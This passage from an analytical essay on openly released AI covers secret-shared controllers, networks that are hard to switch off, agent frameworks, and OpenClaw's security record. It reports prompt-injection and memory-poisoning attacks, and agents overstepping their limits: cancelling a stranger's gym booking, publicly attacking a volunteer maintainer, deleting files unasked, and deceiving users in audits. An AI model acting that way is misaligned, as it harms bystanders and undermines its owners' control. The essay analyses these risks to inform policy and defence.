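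The part Goertzel most wants to protect is the inference controller, which chooses Hyperon's next step of reasoning. He would divide it among many machines by secret sharing, a standard technique in cryptography. Suppose the secret is the number 7, and any two of three machines should be able to recover it. The person sharing it picks a random slope, say 3, and draws a line that starts at 7:

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 11)

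"Modulo 11" means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 11. The three machines receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 2 and 5. Combining the first two shares shows that the line goes from 10 to 2, a change of −8, which equals 3 modulo 11. The slope is therefore 3, and going back one step from x = 1 gives the secret, 10 − 3 = 7. The first share alone reveals nothing about the secret, because for every possible secret from 0 to 10 there is a line that passes through that point.

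Recombining the shares would expose the secret, so Goertzel wants the machines to calculate with them while they are separate. Suppose a second secret, 2, has shares of 7, 1 and 6. The three machines each add their two shares and get 6, 3 and 0. Any two of these totals reveal the sum of the secrets, 9, without revealing the 7 or the 2. Multiplication requires extra messages between the machines, which makes long calculations slow. Goertzel would therefore protect only a thin layer of important decisions and do most of the reasoning in the ordinary way. The protected layer would give out one small instruction at a time, such as a refusal or the choice of which machine should handle a question.

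He also wants the task to determine which machines must cooperate. A simple question might need no special group, while one that draws on biology, chemistry and security might need a minimum number of trusted machines from each field, plus independent checkers and a vote. Even if many machines take part, one of them could be doing all the essential work, and a thief would then need only that one, so the reasoning has to fail without the others.

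### What the plan leaves open

Goertzel acknowledges that imitation is "the real remaining attack". Secret sharing does not stop someone from collecting the network's answers and training a copy on them. He would limit and monitor queries, and he hopes the controller would change too fast for an imitator to keep up. Closed companies can also limit and monitor queries, but Amodei still worries about distillation.

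Fake identities are another problem. In the example above, anyone who ran two of the three machines under different identities would have the secret. A bigger group makes this harder, but a network that strangers can join needs a way to distinguish 600 people from one person with 600 accounts. Goertzel says the scheme depends on a reliable system of identity and reputation.

The scheme also can't stop a properly authorised group from requesting something very harmful. Its mathematics protects the network from thieves, but Goertzel would rely on screening, refusals and human review to prevent misuse by members. Protection would also be incomplete in the early months. A single debugging log that recorded the controller in readable form could defeat the scheme's protection.

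Because Goertzel chose to protect only a thin layer, attackers may also be able to rebuild it. Casper and colleagues looked at arrangements in which a developer keeps part of a model private and lets users run the rest. In small models, attackers can easily reconstruct a small private part, but nobody knows how well such attacks work on large ones. Fully encrypting a model avoids this problem, but existing methods can handle only tens of millions of weights. Goertzel's controller wouldn't be an ordinary piece of a neural network, so these results may not carry over exactly. But he probably faces a similar tradeoff, since a thicker layer would be harder to rebuild but much slower to run.

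Goertzel says the protection would have little downside because there are many good ways to reason, and his team could pick one that happens to need the whole network. This assumes that a portable way of reasoning would work nearly as well. If so, an attacker could take Hyperon's public code and train a portable controller. That would be harder than copying a finished one, since the attacker would have to supply the experience it learns from. The plan therefore protects one particular controller but doesn't stop other people from building an equally dangerous one.

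Goertzel describes his mathematics as "just getting started", and no one is known to have tested the protection by trying to steal a controller that uses it. A useful first test would give a team of attackers the public code, a fixed budget and a limited number of queries, then compare their best copy with the network. Even after a good result, nobody would yet know how capable a system must be before it could cause a catastrophe alone.

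### Switching off a network

If the plan did work, a network that no thief could copy might also be one that nobody could switch off.

Governments can still partly restrict the use of ordinary open weights after release. Kryś and colleagues point out that running a powerful model for many users still takes specialised chips, which are mostly in large data centres. DeepSeek-V3's 671 billion weights take up 671 gigabytes even at one byte each, far more than the memory of an ordinary laptop. A government that can't delete the copies could still order a cloud company to stop running them at scale. This wouldn't stop a criminal with a small model or a few expensive servers, but it would limit the harm from a model that needed thousands of chips.

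A true network of equals could remove even this control. It would run on its members' own machines, and if one failed, the others would reorganise and continue. Some developers want such a network. Nous Research's *Steering the Shoggoth* describes the company's Psyche training network as "fault-tolerant and censorship-resistant". According to its *Announcing Nous Psyche on Solana*, the company planned to screen the suppliers of computing power centrally at first and open the network to everyone over time. Under that plan, the company's ability to stop the network would shrink as the network grew.

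In *Position Paper*, Long (2024) calls this the "No-Off Problem" and argues that decentralised training still reduces the overall risk from frontier AI. That could be right if the main danger is one company having too much control, but it is harder to accept if the network itself is causing the harm.

Machines in Goertzel's network could stop its protected layer by withdrawing, because that layer works only while enough of them cooperate. If 1,000 machines hold shares and any 600 can run the controller, a thief would have to corrupt 600, but 401 could stop the controller by withdrawing. If the threshold were 900, a thief would need 900, and only 101 would have to withdraw. A higher threshold therefore makes the controller harder to steal and easier to stop, but it also makes it easier for saboteurs or a large power cut to stop it. Each machine's ordinary reasoning would continue even if the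 controller stopped.

Whether the machines withdrew together or one at a time would matter a lot. Goertzel's design includes "resharing", in which the network issues new shares, for example when its membership changes. With a threshold of 600, if 401 machines left at once, the remaining 599 would have too few shares to issue new ones. If they left one at a time, the others could replace each of them and carry on. Switching off the controller would therefore require getting 401 owners, probably in many countries, to act at almost the same moment.

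## What an openly released agent framework adds to a model

The choice of agent framework affects both how well a model works and who can stop it. Publishing a framework nevertheless looks much less serious than publishing a model, because a framework contains no weights and can't do anything until someone connects it to a model.

### AutoGPT, BabyAGI and ChaosGPT

Toran Bruce Richards, the founder of a video game company, released AutoGPT on 30 March 2023, about two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. A user gave it a role and some goals, and it repeatedly called an OpenAI model to break the goals into tasks, search the web and save files. The investor Yohei Nakajima published BabyAGI around the same time. It had little more than 100 lines of code and worked through a to-do list. One model call did the top task, another added tasks based on the result, and a third reordered the list.

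Someone soon modified AutoGPT to make ChaosGPT, whose goals included destroying humanity and attaining immortality. It ran GPT-3.5 through OpenAI's official API, according to The Decoder's *ChaosGPT is the first public attempt to destroy humanity with AI*. Vice's *Someone Asked an Autonomous AI to ‘Destroy Humanity’* (2023) reports that ChaosGPT searched Google for the most destructive weapons, found information about a Soviet nuclear bomb from 1961, and started a second agent to help with the research. The second agent replied that it was focused only on peace. ChaosGPT tried to persuade it to help, failed, and went back to Google. In total, the campaign produced two tweets from an account with 19 followers.

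Early agents mostly failed because each step built on the model's earlier mistakes. If a model gets each step right 95% of the time and never recovers from an error, it will finish a 50-step task only about 8% of the time (0.95^50). The models could also read only a short stretch of text at once, so AutoGPT lost track of what it had done and sometimes repeated the same task endlessly. The agents were also expensive to run. GPT-4 cost at least 3 cents per 1,000 tokens of input, so 50 steps with 8,000 tokens each cost at least $12, even if the task failed.

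Better models have fixed much of this without a new kind of loop. At 99.5% accuracy per step, the same 50-step task would succeed about 78% of the time. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent design, reports that SWE-agent, an open framework for repairing software, solved 49% of the problems in a standard test with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 73.2% with the newer Claude Opus 4. Some of that gain could come from the newer model having seen the problems in training, but probably not all of it.

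### How much a better framework helps

The framework, also called a harness or scaffold, can make a big difference to how well the same model performs. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Sonnet 4.5 solved 68% of a set of software problems in SWE-agent but only 34% in a more general framework. GPT-5's score fell from 46% to 12%. The frameworks differ in many ways, so it is hard to tell which difference caused the drops.

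In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) ran a more controlled test, giving five models the same research questions in three designs: a simple loop, a planner followed by an executor, and a team with a planner, an actor and a rater. For Claude Opus 4.7, the choice of design changed the score by up to 28 percentage points on the harder questions. On those questions, Opus gained more from the structured designs than Anthropic's weaker models did, although Starace had predicted before the test that more capable models would depend less on the design. Frameworks may therefore continue to matter as models improve.

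The differences between popular open frameworks are much smaller. Vats and Golev (2026), in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, tested two models in Goose, OpenCode and OpenHands on 50 tasks. Each model's success rate differed by at most 8 percentage points (four tasks) between frameworks, and only the largest gap was clearly more than chance. *BankerToolBench* (2026) compared the same three frameworks on investment banking work and found that the choice of framework had a fairly small effect on quality but a large effect on running time.

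Company frameworks don't have a consistent advantage either. *Beyond Final Scores* (2026) tested three models on AI research tasks, using Claude Code, each model's own framework and the open-source OpenCode. Switching frameworks changed a model's best score out of three attempts by at most 0.035. METR, a non-profit that measures what agents can do, found in *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) that neither product beat METR's own simpler frameworks. However, *AgencyBench* (2026) found that Claude Opus 4.5 did 20.5% better in Anthropic's own toolkit than in a general one. Two Chinese open-weight models also did better in Anthropic's toolkit, by 10.6% and 8.6%, although the comparison covered only ten scenarios.

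A likely explanation is that an unsuitable framework wastes much of a model's ability, while several good ones get roughly the same performance from it. The first good open framework could therefore greatly increase what people can do with a model, while a fifth might add very little.

Cost, which success rates alone don't measure, may be an exception. Vats and Golev found that one framework could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. If a fraud costs $4 to attempt in one framework and 10 cents in another, a criminal with $400 can make 100 attempts in the first or 4,000 in the second.

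### The two scores on ARC-AGI-3

The harness seems to have a very large effect on GPT-6 Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports 62.7% with one harness and 98.6% with another, both at the maximum reasoning setting. The second harness scored 99.9% at a different reasoning setting.

The Standard harness gives every company's model the same minimal interface, and the model has to choose which notes to keep. The Provider Adapter uses two features that OpenAI built for its own models. One preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests, and the other, compaction, shortens long conversations, as Codex does. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter, even when reasoning effort was set to "none".

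OpenAI had found the same problem in July with an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages when the conversation became too long. Keeping the reasoning and turning on compaction raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%.

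ARC Prize's results are good evidence that memory matters, but they aren't a comparison of open and closed frameworks. ARC Prize publishes its testing code, and much of the difference comes from features of OpenAI's service. Outsiders can't read the reasoning that the service preserves, and OpenAI could withdraw the feature. An open framework can use the feature only when calling OpenAI's models. However, someone running an open-weight model can usually save its reasoning as ordinary text, so open projects can copy the basic idea.

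The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the Standard harness, so the fair comparison was with the 62.7% Astra scored using that same harness. The improvement from 7.8% to 62.7% is still large, and it came from the model.

### Who can monitor, revoke and patch

Control over an agent depends on both parts. The table assumes that a company with a closed framework runs it on its own computers.

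| Framework and model | Example | Who can monitor use | Who can revoke access | Who can patch it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both closed | ChatGPT Agent | OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI, for everyone at once |
| Open framework, closed model | OpenClaw with Claude | Anthropic sees what reaches the model; the user can log the rest | Anthropic can close the account, but the user keeps the framework | Anthropic updates the model; the framework's maintainers publish fixes that users must install |
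| Closed framework, open model | A company's online agent using DeepSeek's weights | The company running the agent, but not DeepSeek | The company running the agent, but not DeepSeek | The company running the agent |
| Both open | OpenClaw with a model on the user's own machine | The user | No outside developer | Developers publish new versions, but the user decides whether to install them |

ChaosGPT's code was public, but it needed a reply from OpenAI's model at every step, so the company could have stopped it by closing one account. The second agent's refusal came from the model, not from AutoGPT. If ChaosGPT had used downloaded weights, its owner could have retrained them to remove such refusals, and no company would have seen the requests.

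This point of control still covers a lot of use. *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), guidance from the Singaporean government agency IMDA, explains that OpenClaw typically relies on an outside model such as Claude or GPT. It treats this as a privacy risk because the framework may send private files and emails to the model's provider without the user realising. The same data lets the provider notice misuse.

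But model companies can't detect all misuse. A criminal could split a job into harmless-looking requests, or send different parts to different companies. Someone who loses an account can connect the framework to a competitor's model, or to a downloaded one. Cutting people off therefore denies them the best models but doesn't stop them from using agents. If open-weight models are about six months behind the best closed ones, a ban sets a determined user back by roughly six months.

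The point of control could also become less important as companies look for cheaper models. The payments company Revolut moved 2,000 engineers from Claude and Codex to Chinese open-weight models and cut its coding costs by 90%, according to Cybernews' *Open models promise cheaper AI. But can they keep it secure?*. The article also cites a survey in which nearly six in ten senior executives planned to use more open-weight models over the next year. Anthropic and OpenAI will no longer see the requests that companies move elsewhere.

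Open frameworks have an advantage in patching because anyone can find a flaw and propose a fix. OpenClaw had published more than 100 updates by late April 2026, according to IMDA. But a public fix also shows attackers what was wrong, so people who don't install the fix may be in more danger than before.

### Ordinary code or an upgrade for everyone

People who think releasing a framework adds little risk can point out how simple the loop is. Nakajima needed about 100 lines, and METR got good results from a loop that takes an action, reads the result and repeats. Two people published AutoGPT and BabyAGI independently at almost the same time, so keeping one of them private would have achieved little. By the marginal-risk method, the baseline for a skilled attacker is a framework they could write in a few days.

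This argument is convincing about skilled attackers, but most people were never going to write their own framework. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that OpenClaw gained over 250,000 stars (a kind of bookmark) on GitHub within four months. Stars don't measure active users, but they suggest how fast a framework can spread. OpenClaw's users have already connected their email, granted permissions and installed extensions. When a better model comes out, they can change one setting and have a more capable agent the same day.

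Suppose a million people have a framework, and 1,000 of them each use it to attempt ten frauds a month. If each attempt takes 50 steps, all of which must be right, and the model gets 95% of steps right, about 800 of the 10,000 attempts succeed. With a new model that gets 99.5% right, about 7,800 succeed, even though the framework's developers haven't released anything new. The new model's developer may have underestimated this danger if it tested the model only in a poor framework.

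A closed model might refuse to help with many of these frauds, and its developer could tighten the safeguards when the problem became clear. The developer of an open-weight model can't tighten safeguards on copies people already have, and so needs to test the model in the best available frameworks before release. Even those tests wouldn't cover a better framework that someone might publish the following month.

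Agent frameworks also add risks. Zheng and colleagues cite tests of OpenClaw and five related frameworks, all of which had serious security weaknesses and posed far greater risks than the underlying models used alone. An agent that misunderstands an instruction can delete the user's files, whereas a model alone would produce a bad answer. Making an agent loop safe enough for a million inexperienced people is much harder than writing a simple one.

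### What developers disclose about safety

*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) examined what the developers of 30 widely used agents had made public by the end of 2025. It checked for eight kinds of safety information about each agent, such as test results and protection against harmful actions, and found nothing for 135 of the 240 entries (56%). Only four agents had safety reports about the agent itself and not just its model, and 23 had no public information about outside testing.

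Missing documents don't prove that the developers did no testing. But a report on the model alone isn't enough for an agent, because the agent's tools, memory and permissions also affect what it does. Nearly all the agents relied on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, which meant that many of the agent developers couldn't inspect or change the weights.

Seven of the 30 agents in the Index had open frameworks. One of them, OpenAI's Codex, had its own safety report. Two others, Alibaba's MobileAgent and n8n, lacked a documented way to stop the agent while it was working, as did two of the closed products. Anthropic's Claude Code, which Staufer and colleagues class as closed, was the only agent with information in all eight categories. Seven open frameworks are too few to show whether openness makes developers more forthcoming. The Index also left out frameworks that require programming skill to set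 up, which excludes many community projects.

Public code lets outsiders check how a framework asks for permission, even if its developers haven't documented it. But outsiders can't learn from the code whether a company ran a safety test and withheld a bad result.

### The case against full autonomy

Some researchers think that certain agents shouldn't exist, whether open or closed. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), by Mitchell, Ghosh and colleagues, who all worked at Hugging Face, describes five levels of autonomy. At the lowest, the model's output has no effect on what the program does next. Higher up, the model chooses which tools to use and when, but people decide which tools exist. At the highest, the system writes and runs its own code beyond any limits people have set.

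Mitchell and colleagues argue that risks to people grow as users give up control to an agent. Developers can block a dangerous action if they control the code an agent can reach, but an agent that writes new code might find a way around the block. Mitchell and colleagues cite an incident in 1980, when American computers wrongly reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems. They want agents to remain only partly autonomous, with reliable ways for people to override them.

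Their evidence is a review of products, news and research rather than an experiment. They accept that some benefits, such as giving people more help, can increase with autonomy, but they see no clear benefit in giving up control completely. They consider the objection that AGI would have to be fully autonomous, and reply that people should always keep some control over any AGI they build. Keeping that control would be difficult for a project like Hyperon, which Goertzel wants to be able to rewrite its own code.

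The missile example also depends on people having a second source of information and the time to check it. Someone who approves hundreds of agent actions a day may have neither. Human approval is most useful for a few important actions, such as making a payment or deleting files, where the user is likely to stop and read.

Open frameworks make Mitchell and colleagues' limit hard to enforce. Codex already writes and runs code, usually inside its sandbox. If the owner of an open framework removes this kind of sandbox and the approval rules, a partly autonomous agent can become fully autonomous without any change to the model. AutoGPT had a "continuous" mode that let it run without stopping for approval. A company with a closed agent can enforce stricter rules, but it may choose not to. Perplexity's Comet, a closed browser agent in the Index, continues without approval once started.

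IMDA recommends putting the off switch, the network limits and the activity log in a separate system that the agent can't change. That would preserve some human control even if the agent wrote its own code. The separate system would protect careful owners from their agents, but an owner who wanted a fully autonomous agent could leave it out.

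## What OpenClaw's first year showed

OpenClaw gives some idea of how owners use this freedom. Peter Steinberger released it in November 2025, and *Agents Unleashed* lists its earlier names as WhatsApp Relay, Clawdbot and Moltbot. In late January 2026, it gained over 85,000 GitHub stars in about a week, according to Palo Alto Networks' *OpenClaw (formerly Moltbot, Clawdbot) May Signal the Next AI Security Crisis* (2026).

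OpenClaw had 363,000 GitHub stars in April, according to an article from United Nations University, and about 388,000 on 26 August, according to GitHub's *OpenClaw went viral. Meet the maintainers building and securing it*. Growth had slowed a lot by then, and large companies were offering similar agents inside products that people already paid for. TechSpot found that the remaining users mostly used OpenClaw for modest jobs, such as watching an inbox for important messages.

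### What makes it useful and risky

OpenClaw's main program, the Gateway, runs all the time on the user's computer. It passes messages between chat apps such as WhatsApp, the agent's tools, and a language model that usually runs elsewhere. According to another United Nations University article, the agent also reads a checklist every 30 minutes by default, so it can start a task without a new message.

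The agent gets the same permissions as the account that installed it. On a family laptop, that could give it access to tax returns, private photographs and saved passwords. IMDA warns that an attacker who takes over the agent also gets every login it uses. OpenClaw has a sandbox that can limit the damage, but users have to turn it on.

OpenClaw also keeps a memory between conversations. This saves users from repeating their preferences, but a harmful note in memory can survive a restart and affect the agent weeks later. Users can add abilities by installing "skills", which are files of instructions and code. Anyone can upload one to ClawHub, the project's public marketplace.

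Steinberger designed OpenClaw for one trusted person per agent. If someone connects it to a shared Slack channel, it may follow instructions from anyone who posts there. He reasonably considers this a misuse, but many people installed OpenClaw without knowing that it was designed this way.

### Security flaws and exposed installations

One of the most serious early flaws, publicly catalogued as CVE-2026-25253, let an attacker take control of a user's OpenClaw if the user opened a malicious web page. The attacker could then turn off its safety controls and run commands on the computer. The University of Toronto's *OpenClaw vulnerability notification* explains that even installations that accepted connections only from the same computer were vulnerable. OpenClaw fixed the flaw in late January, before its public disclosure on 3 February.

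IMDA reports that one database listed over 400 OpenClaw CVEs by late April, including more than 100 of high severity and more than 10 critical. GCVE's *CVE-2026-41296* (2026) describes a flaw in versions before 2026.3.31 that let attackers read files outside the optional sandbox.

Some users made things worse by putting their installations on the public internet. The security company Censys found 21,639 of these on 31 January, according to SecurityWeek. United Nations University later gave a figure of 135,000 for early 2026, and *ASTELD* (2026), a study of autonomous agents, cites reports of over 500,000. The methods may have differed, so these figures can't show how fast the problem grew.

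An exposed installation isn't necessarily easy to break into. *ASTELD* reports that more than 30,000 had serious security risks, and that attackers could use known flaws to take over more than 15,000, or about 3% of 500,000.

### Malicious skills

Koi Security found 341 malicious skills on ClawHub on 1 February and 824 by 16 February. Some looked like YouTube downloaders or cryptocurrency trackers but installed a program that steals data from Macs. The attackers didn't need to exploit a software flaw, because the victims installed the malware themselves.

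OpenClaw began scanning skills with VirusTotal, a service that checks files for malware, and later added other scanners. This helps, but the scanners often disagree. Zheng and colleagues cite a study of 67,453 submissions to ClawHub in which over 80% of the flagged skills were flagged by only one of three scanners, and just 0.69% by all three. Unlike VirusTotal, Nvidia's SkillSpector also looks for harmful instructions written in ordinary language.

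Using several scanners catches more bad skills, but it also blocks more good ones. In one spring month, ClawHub's moderators closed around 460 appeals from people whose skills the automatic check had wrongly marked as suspicious.

### Prompt injection

In prompt injection, an attacker plants text in a web page or email, and the agent follows it as if it came from the user. The model receives the user's request and the planted text together, and it can't always distinguish which one has authority. An attacker may therefore not need to break into OpenClaw or persuade anyone to install anything.

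Memory makes this harder to handle. IMDA gives an example in which two stored instructions each look sensible but later combine to send private data to an outsider. A filter that checks each message separately could miss both. Zheng and colleagues cite a test on a live installation in which tampering with the agent's capabilities, identity or knowledge raised the success rate of attacks from about 25% to between 64% and 74%.

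OpenClaw's developers can fix a particular route of attack, but they can't patch a language model to reliably distinguish instructions from information. A researcher told Fortune (2026) that giving these agents more access makes them both more interesting and more dangerous.

### Agents that went too far

Some of the strangest failures happened without an attacker. In February, an account that appeared to be running OpenClaw offered a small performance improvement to matplotlib, a popular open-source program for drawing charts. Scott Shambaugh, one of its volunteer maintainers, rejected it. The agent replied with a link to a blog post it had written accusing him of prejudice, as Willison recounts.

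The blog post doesn't show how much of this the agent's owner had asked for. Willison thought the agent was acting fairly autonomously. Either way, the agent publicly attacked a volunteer who had turned down a minor change, and it could write as many posts as its owner would pay for.

The other well-known case was in August, when an Australian man asked his agent to book a gym class. It found a flaw in the booking system and reserved classes months further ahead than the gym allowed. He then asked it to move him up a waiting list, and it found it could cancel other people's places. It "tested" this by cancelling the place of the person at the front of the queue, which moved the man from fourth to third. He asked the agent to undo the cancellation, but it couldn't, according to Engadget's *An OpenClaw agent reportedly hacked a gym's booking system*.

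The Australian government's cyber security agency called this specification gaming, where an AI achieves the stated goal in a way the user didn't intend (ASD, 2026). The agent was running Claude Opus 4.6 (Willison, 2026), so Anthropic could have refused the requests, but they may have looked to the company like ordinary work on a booking website.

### What researchers found in tests

In *A Trajectory-Based Safety Audit of Clawdbot (OpenClaw)*, Hu, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave the agent 34 tasks and recorded every message, tool call and result. They took 27 from existing safety tests and wrote the other seven. OpenClaw ran on MiniMax's M2.1 model, with access to a real computer and no sandbox. For anything that needed a login, such as sending an email, the agent wrote down what it would have done. An automated judge and human reviewers decided whether each run was safe, and they agreed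 on all 34.

The overall safety rate was 58.9%, which seems to be the average of the scores in six categories:

| What the tasks tested | Safe runs |
|---|---|
| Making up facts | 100% |
| Care in routine work | 75% |
| Deceiving the user about what it had done | 71% |
| Resisting prompt injection and similar tricks | 57% |
| Avoiding excessive steps towards an ambitious goal | 50% |
| Handling ambiguous requests | 0% |

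The last and most worrying result is that in every ambiguous task, the agent guessed at what the user meant and took serious actions, such as deleting files, without asking. In one of these tasks, a user in a hurry asked it to delete the large files in a folder because they were causing delays. Some of those files could have been temporary copies, and others the only backups.

Each category had only a few tasks, so the percentages are rough. They also apply to only one model, and a better one might ask more questions. But people often give vague instructions, especially when messaging an assistant from a phone, so ordinary users are likely to run into this failure.

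Wang, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants*, tried 205 attacks on OpenClaw and five products that Chinese companies have built on it. The attacks covered 13 stages of a break-in, from looking around a computer to stealing or destroying data. This table gives the share of attacks that succeeded:

| Product | Company | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
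| MaxClaw | MiniMax | 16% |
| OpenClaw | None (the original project) | 19% |
| ArkClaw | Volcano Engine | 30% |
| KimiClaw | Moonshot | 41% |
| AutoClaw | Z.ai | 50% |
| QClaw | Tencent | 55% |

The products didn't all use the same model, so the table can't show which framework is safest. But Wang and colleagues ran OpenClaw with two models, including Kimi K2.5, which KimiClaw also uses. With GPT-5.4 mini, 40 of the 205 attacks on OpenClaw succeeded. With Kimi K2.5, 50 did. In KimiClaw, 84 attacks succeeded with the same Kimi model. In this comparison, changing the framework made a bigger difference than changing the model.

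The totals also mix trivial and serious attacks. Those that succeeded most often mainly involved listing network settings or searching for files, which an administrator might legitimately ask an agent to do. None of the 15 attempts to send stolen data out of OpenClaw succeeded with GPT-5.4 mini, but three did with Kimi K2.5.

Other tests give very different results. Zheng and colleagues cite one in which OpenClaw's default protections stopped an average of 17% of attacks across 47 scenarios, whereas Wang and colleagues' GPT-5.4 mini version stopped about 80%. The researchers chose different attacks and settings, so none of these figures measures OpenClaw's general level of safety.

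In *Agents of Chaos*, a paper from February, 20 researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found serious failures. Steinberger objected on the OpenClaw blog that the test was unfair because the researchers had turned off the guardrails, given the agents administrator powers and used no sandbox. Most of this wasn't the normal setup, but the sandbox is off unless users turn it on, so that part of the test was realistic.

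### The repairs

The project responded quickly to early criticism of its security. A security blogger at jcmunera, who had called OpenClaw's security bad, counted over 40 fixes in the next 16 days. OpenClaw also appointed a security adviser. Later in February, it fixed a flaw known as ClawJacked within 24 hours, according to TechRadar's *'A human-chosen password doesn't stand a chance'*.

The maintainers soon had more reports than they could easily handle. Steinberger counted 1,309 between 10 January and 30 April, or about 12 a day. The project published 535 of them as real problems and closed 746 as invalid. Of the 109 reports labelled critical, it rejected 95. Some people had reported that OpenClaw can run commands, which it is designed to do.

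Steinberger also wrote that new reports had dropped significantly. But *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026) found 602 published advisories by 15 May, so the project had published at least 67 more in about two weeks. Although some of these may have come from older reports, the increase suggests that OpenClaw still had many flaws left to find.

Trail of Bits, a security company, checked OpenClaw more systematically through a programme it runs with OpenAI. Its *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026) describes pairing its engineers with maintainers and using AI models to search open-source projects for bugs. ClawBeat's *OpenClaw Completes Security Audit* (2026), a machine-written summary of the project's own September announcement, reports 24 confirmed vulnerabilities, none critical: 2 high, 16 medium and 6 low severity. OpenClaw fixed everything that needed action in two stable releases.

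Several of the flaws involved permissions that changed or got lost during a long task. Suppose a manager lets a colleague use an agent at 11 o'clock and withdraws permission at noon. Any task already running should then lose its access, but it will keep that access if the program checks permission only at the start. Ordinary software can have this problem, but it is more serious in an agent that works for hours and passes jobs to other agents.

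The audit found no critical flaws, which was encouraging after such a bad start. However, it came from a programme run by the company that employs OpenClaw's founder, and the auditors may have missed flaws beyond the 24 they found.

### Version 2.0 and Singapore's advice

Version 2.0, released at the end of August, keeps passwords and other secrets out of the chat history, and an approval expires if the automation it covers changes its behaviour. Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite* adds that this version will not finish a network installation that would let anyone access OpenClaw without logging in.

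OpenClaw's sandbox is still off by default and its stored secrets aren't encrypted, according to ClawBeat's *OpenClaw 2.0 pours glitter on slow-burning security dumpster fire* (2026), which summarises an article in The Register. The developers also warn that the controls for sharing an agent are not a security boundary. Sharing fits badly with a design meant for one trusted person, and a team could easily mistake read-only access for a security barrier.

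The developers leave the sandbox off by default because a sandboxed agent can't reach all of a user's files, so a new user who asks it to find a receipt may conclude that it doesn't work. But most people keep the default settings, so the developers are in effect choosing for them.

Singapore's guidance, published in May, puts much of the work on users. IMDA advises them to:

- keep OpenClaw off computers that hold sensitive data, and away from financial transactions
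- use several agents with narrow jobs instead of one that can do everything
- give each agent its own accounts and passwords
- make approval of irreversible actions a rule in the software, because an agent can forget a written instruction
- save the activity log somewhere permanent, because by default it disappears when the computer restarts

It also recommends asking the agent to "clean up the folder" and checking that it stops for approval before deleting anything. OpenClaw failed almost exactly this kind of request in Hu and colleagues' test.

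This is good advice, and a company with a security team could follow it, but a student who wants help with email probably won't buy a second computer and set up separate accounts. Following all of it would also remove much of OpenClaw's appeal, because a personal assistant is much less useful without access to personal data.

### Whether public code led to faster repair

Steinberger argues that OpenClaw got safer quickly because it is open. Outsiders did find many of the flaws. Endor Labs reported six that the project had patched by mid-February, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Reveal Six New OpenClaw Vulnerabilities*, and other security companies found more. Version 2.0 alone had 933 contributors.

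The fastest repairs compare well with those in other software. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (2026) found that developers of MCP servers, which connect models to tools, took an average of 37.3 days to fix a flaw after its disclosure. The unfixed flaws had been public for an average of 92.3 days. *SoK* (2026) found that bugs in operating-system kernels were repaired a median of 35 days after the first crash.

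Public code can't be the whole explanation for how quickly OpenClaw fixed ClawJacked, because those MCP servers also had public records of their flaws and repairs, and their developers were much slower. OpenClaw was famous, so researchers wanted credit for breaking it, and rich companies lent it staff and tools. An obscure project with the same licence might wait months for anyone to examine its code.

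ClawJacked is also only one case, and probably not a typical one. An average repair time for OpenClaw is hard to calculate because *Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* couldn't trace the repair for 130 of the 602 advisories. A fair test of openness would compare OpenClaw with a closed agent of similar size and popularity, but no public record of a closed agent's repair times has turned up.

The evidence supports a weaker claim than Steinberger's. Public code made it easier for outsiders to find and repair flaws once many were interested. It also made the flaws easier to count, so OpenClaw's long list of known flaws doesn't show that it was less secure than closed agents, which may have flaws that only their makers know about. But IMDA points out that OpenClaw hadn't been extensively tested for security before its release. A more careful developer could have caught some of the quickly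 repaired problems before anyone installed it.

### Whether users installed the repairs

A security fix protects only the users who install it, however quickly it is released. On 12 March, OpenClaw released a fix for a flaw that let some malicious web pages take control of an agent. SOUL.md, a newsletter for OpenClaw users, covered the release under the title *The patch shipped today. 40,000 instances are still exposed* (2026). That same month, WASOC's *OpenClaw Critical Vulnerabilities* (2026) still warned about versions from before the end of January, though the Western Australian government, which issued the warning, had no reports of attacks on its own networks.

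Attackers could take over 15,000 installations through known flaws, which is the best evidence that many people didn't update. The true number of outdated copies could be much higher, since internet scans can't find a copy on a laptop behind a home router. CVE-2026-25253 also affected copies behind routers.

OpenClaw's frequent releases made updating tiresome. Before version 2.0, the project made 106 releases in 230 days by its own count, or about one every two days. Some broke things, and in July users complained that the Gateway wouldn't start after an update. Someone whose assistant has stopped working twice may sensibly skip the next update and so miss a security fix. The project has since added a slower release channel for people who want fewer changes, which should help.

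### Which failures closed agents share

A closed agent that runs on its maker's servers avoids some of these problems. The company can repair every copy overnight and withdraw a malicious add-on from everyone at once, and its customers can't leave the control panel open to the internet. ClawHub can remove a malicious skill from its site but can't be sure of reaching every computer that has it.

The other failures have much less to do with openness. A closed agent also has to read emails and web pages written by strangers, so it is vulnerable to prompt injection too, and it can also misunderstand a vague request and delete the wrong files. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reported the gym booking alongside a series of more serious incidents. Some of the worst that summer involved agents from closed laboratories, including the OpenAI agents that broke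 into Hugging Face.

Closing OpenClaw's code would therefore have done little to protect the person who lost their place at the gym. Requiring the agent to ask before changing anyone else's booking might have prevented the loss, whether its code was open or closed.

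## Whether many independent systems defend better than a few

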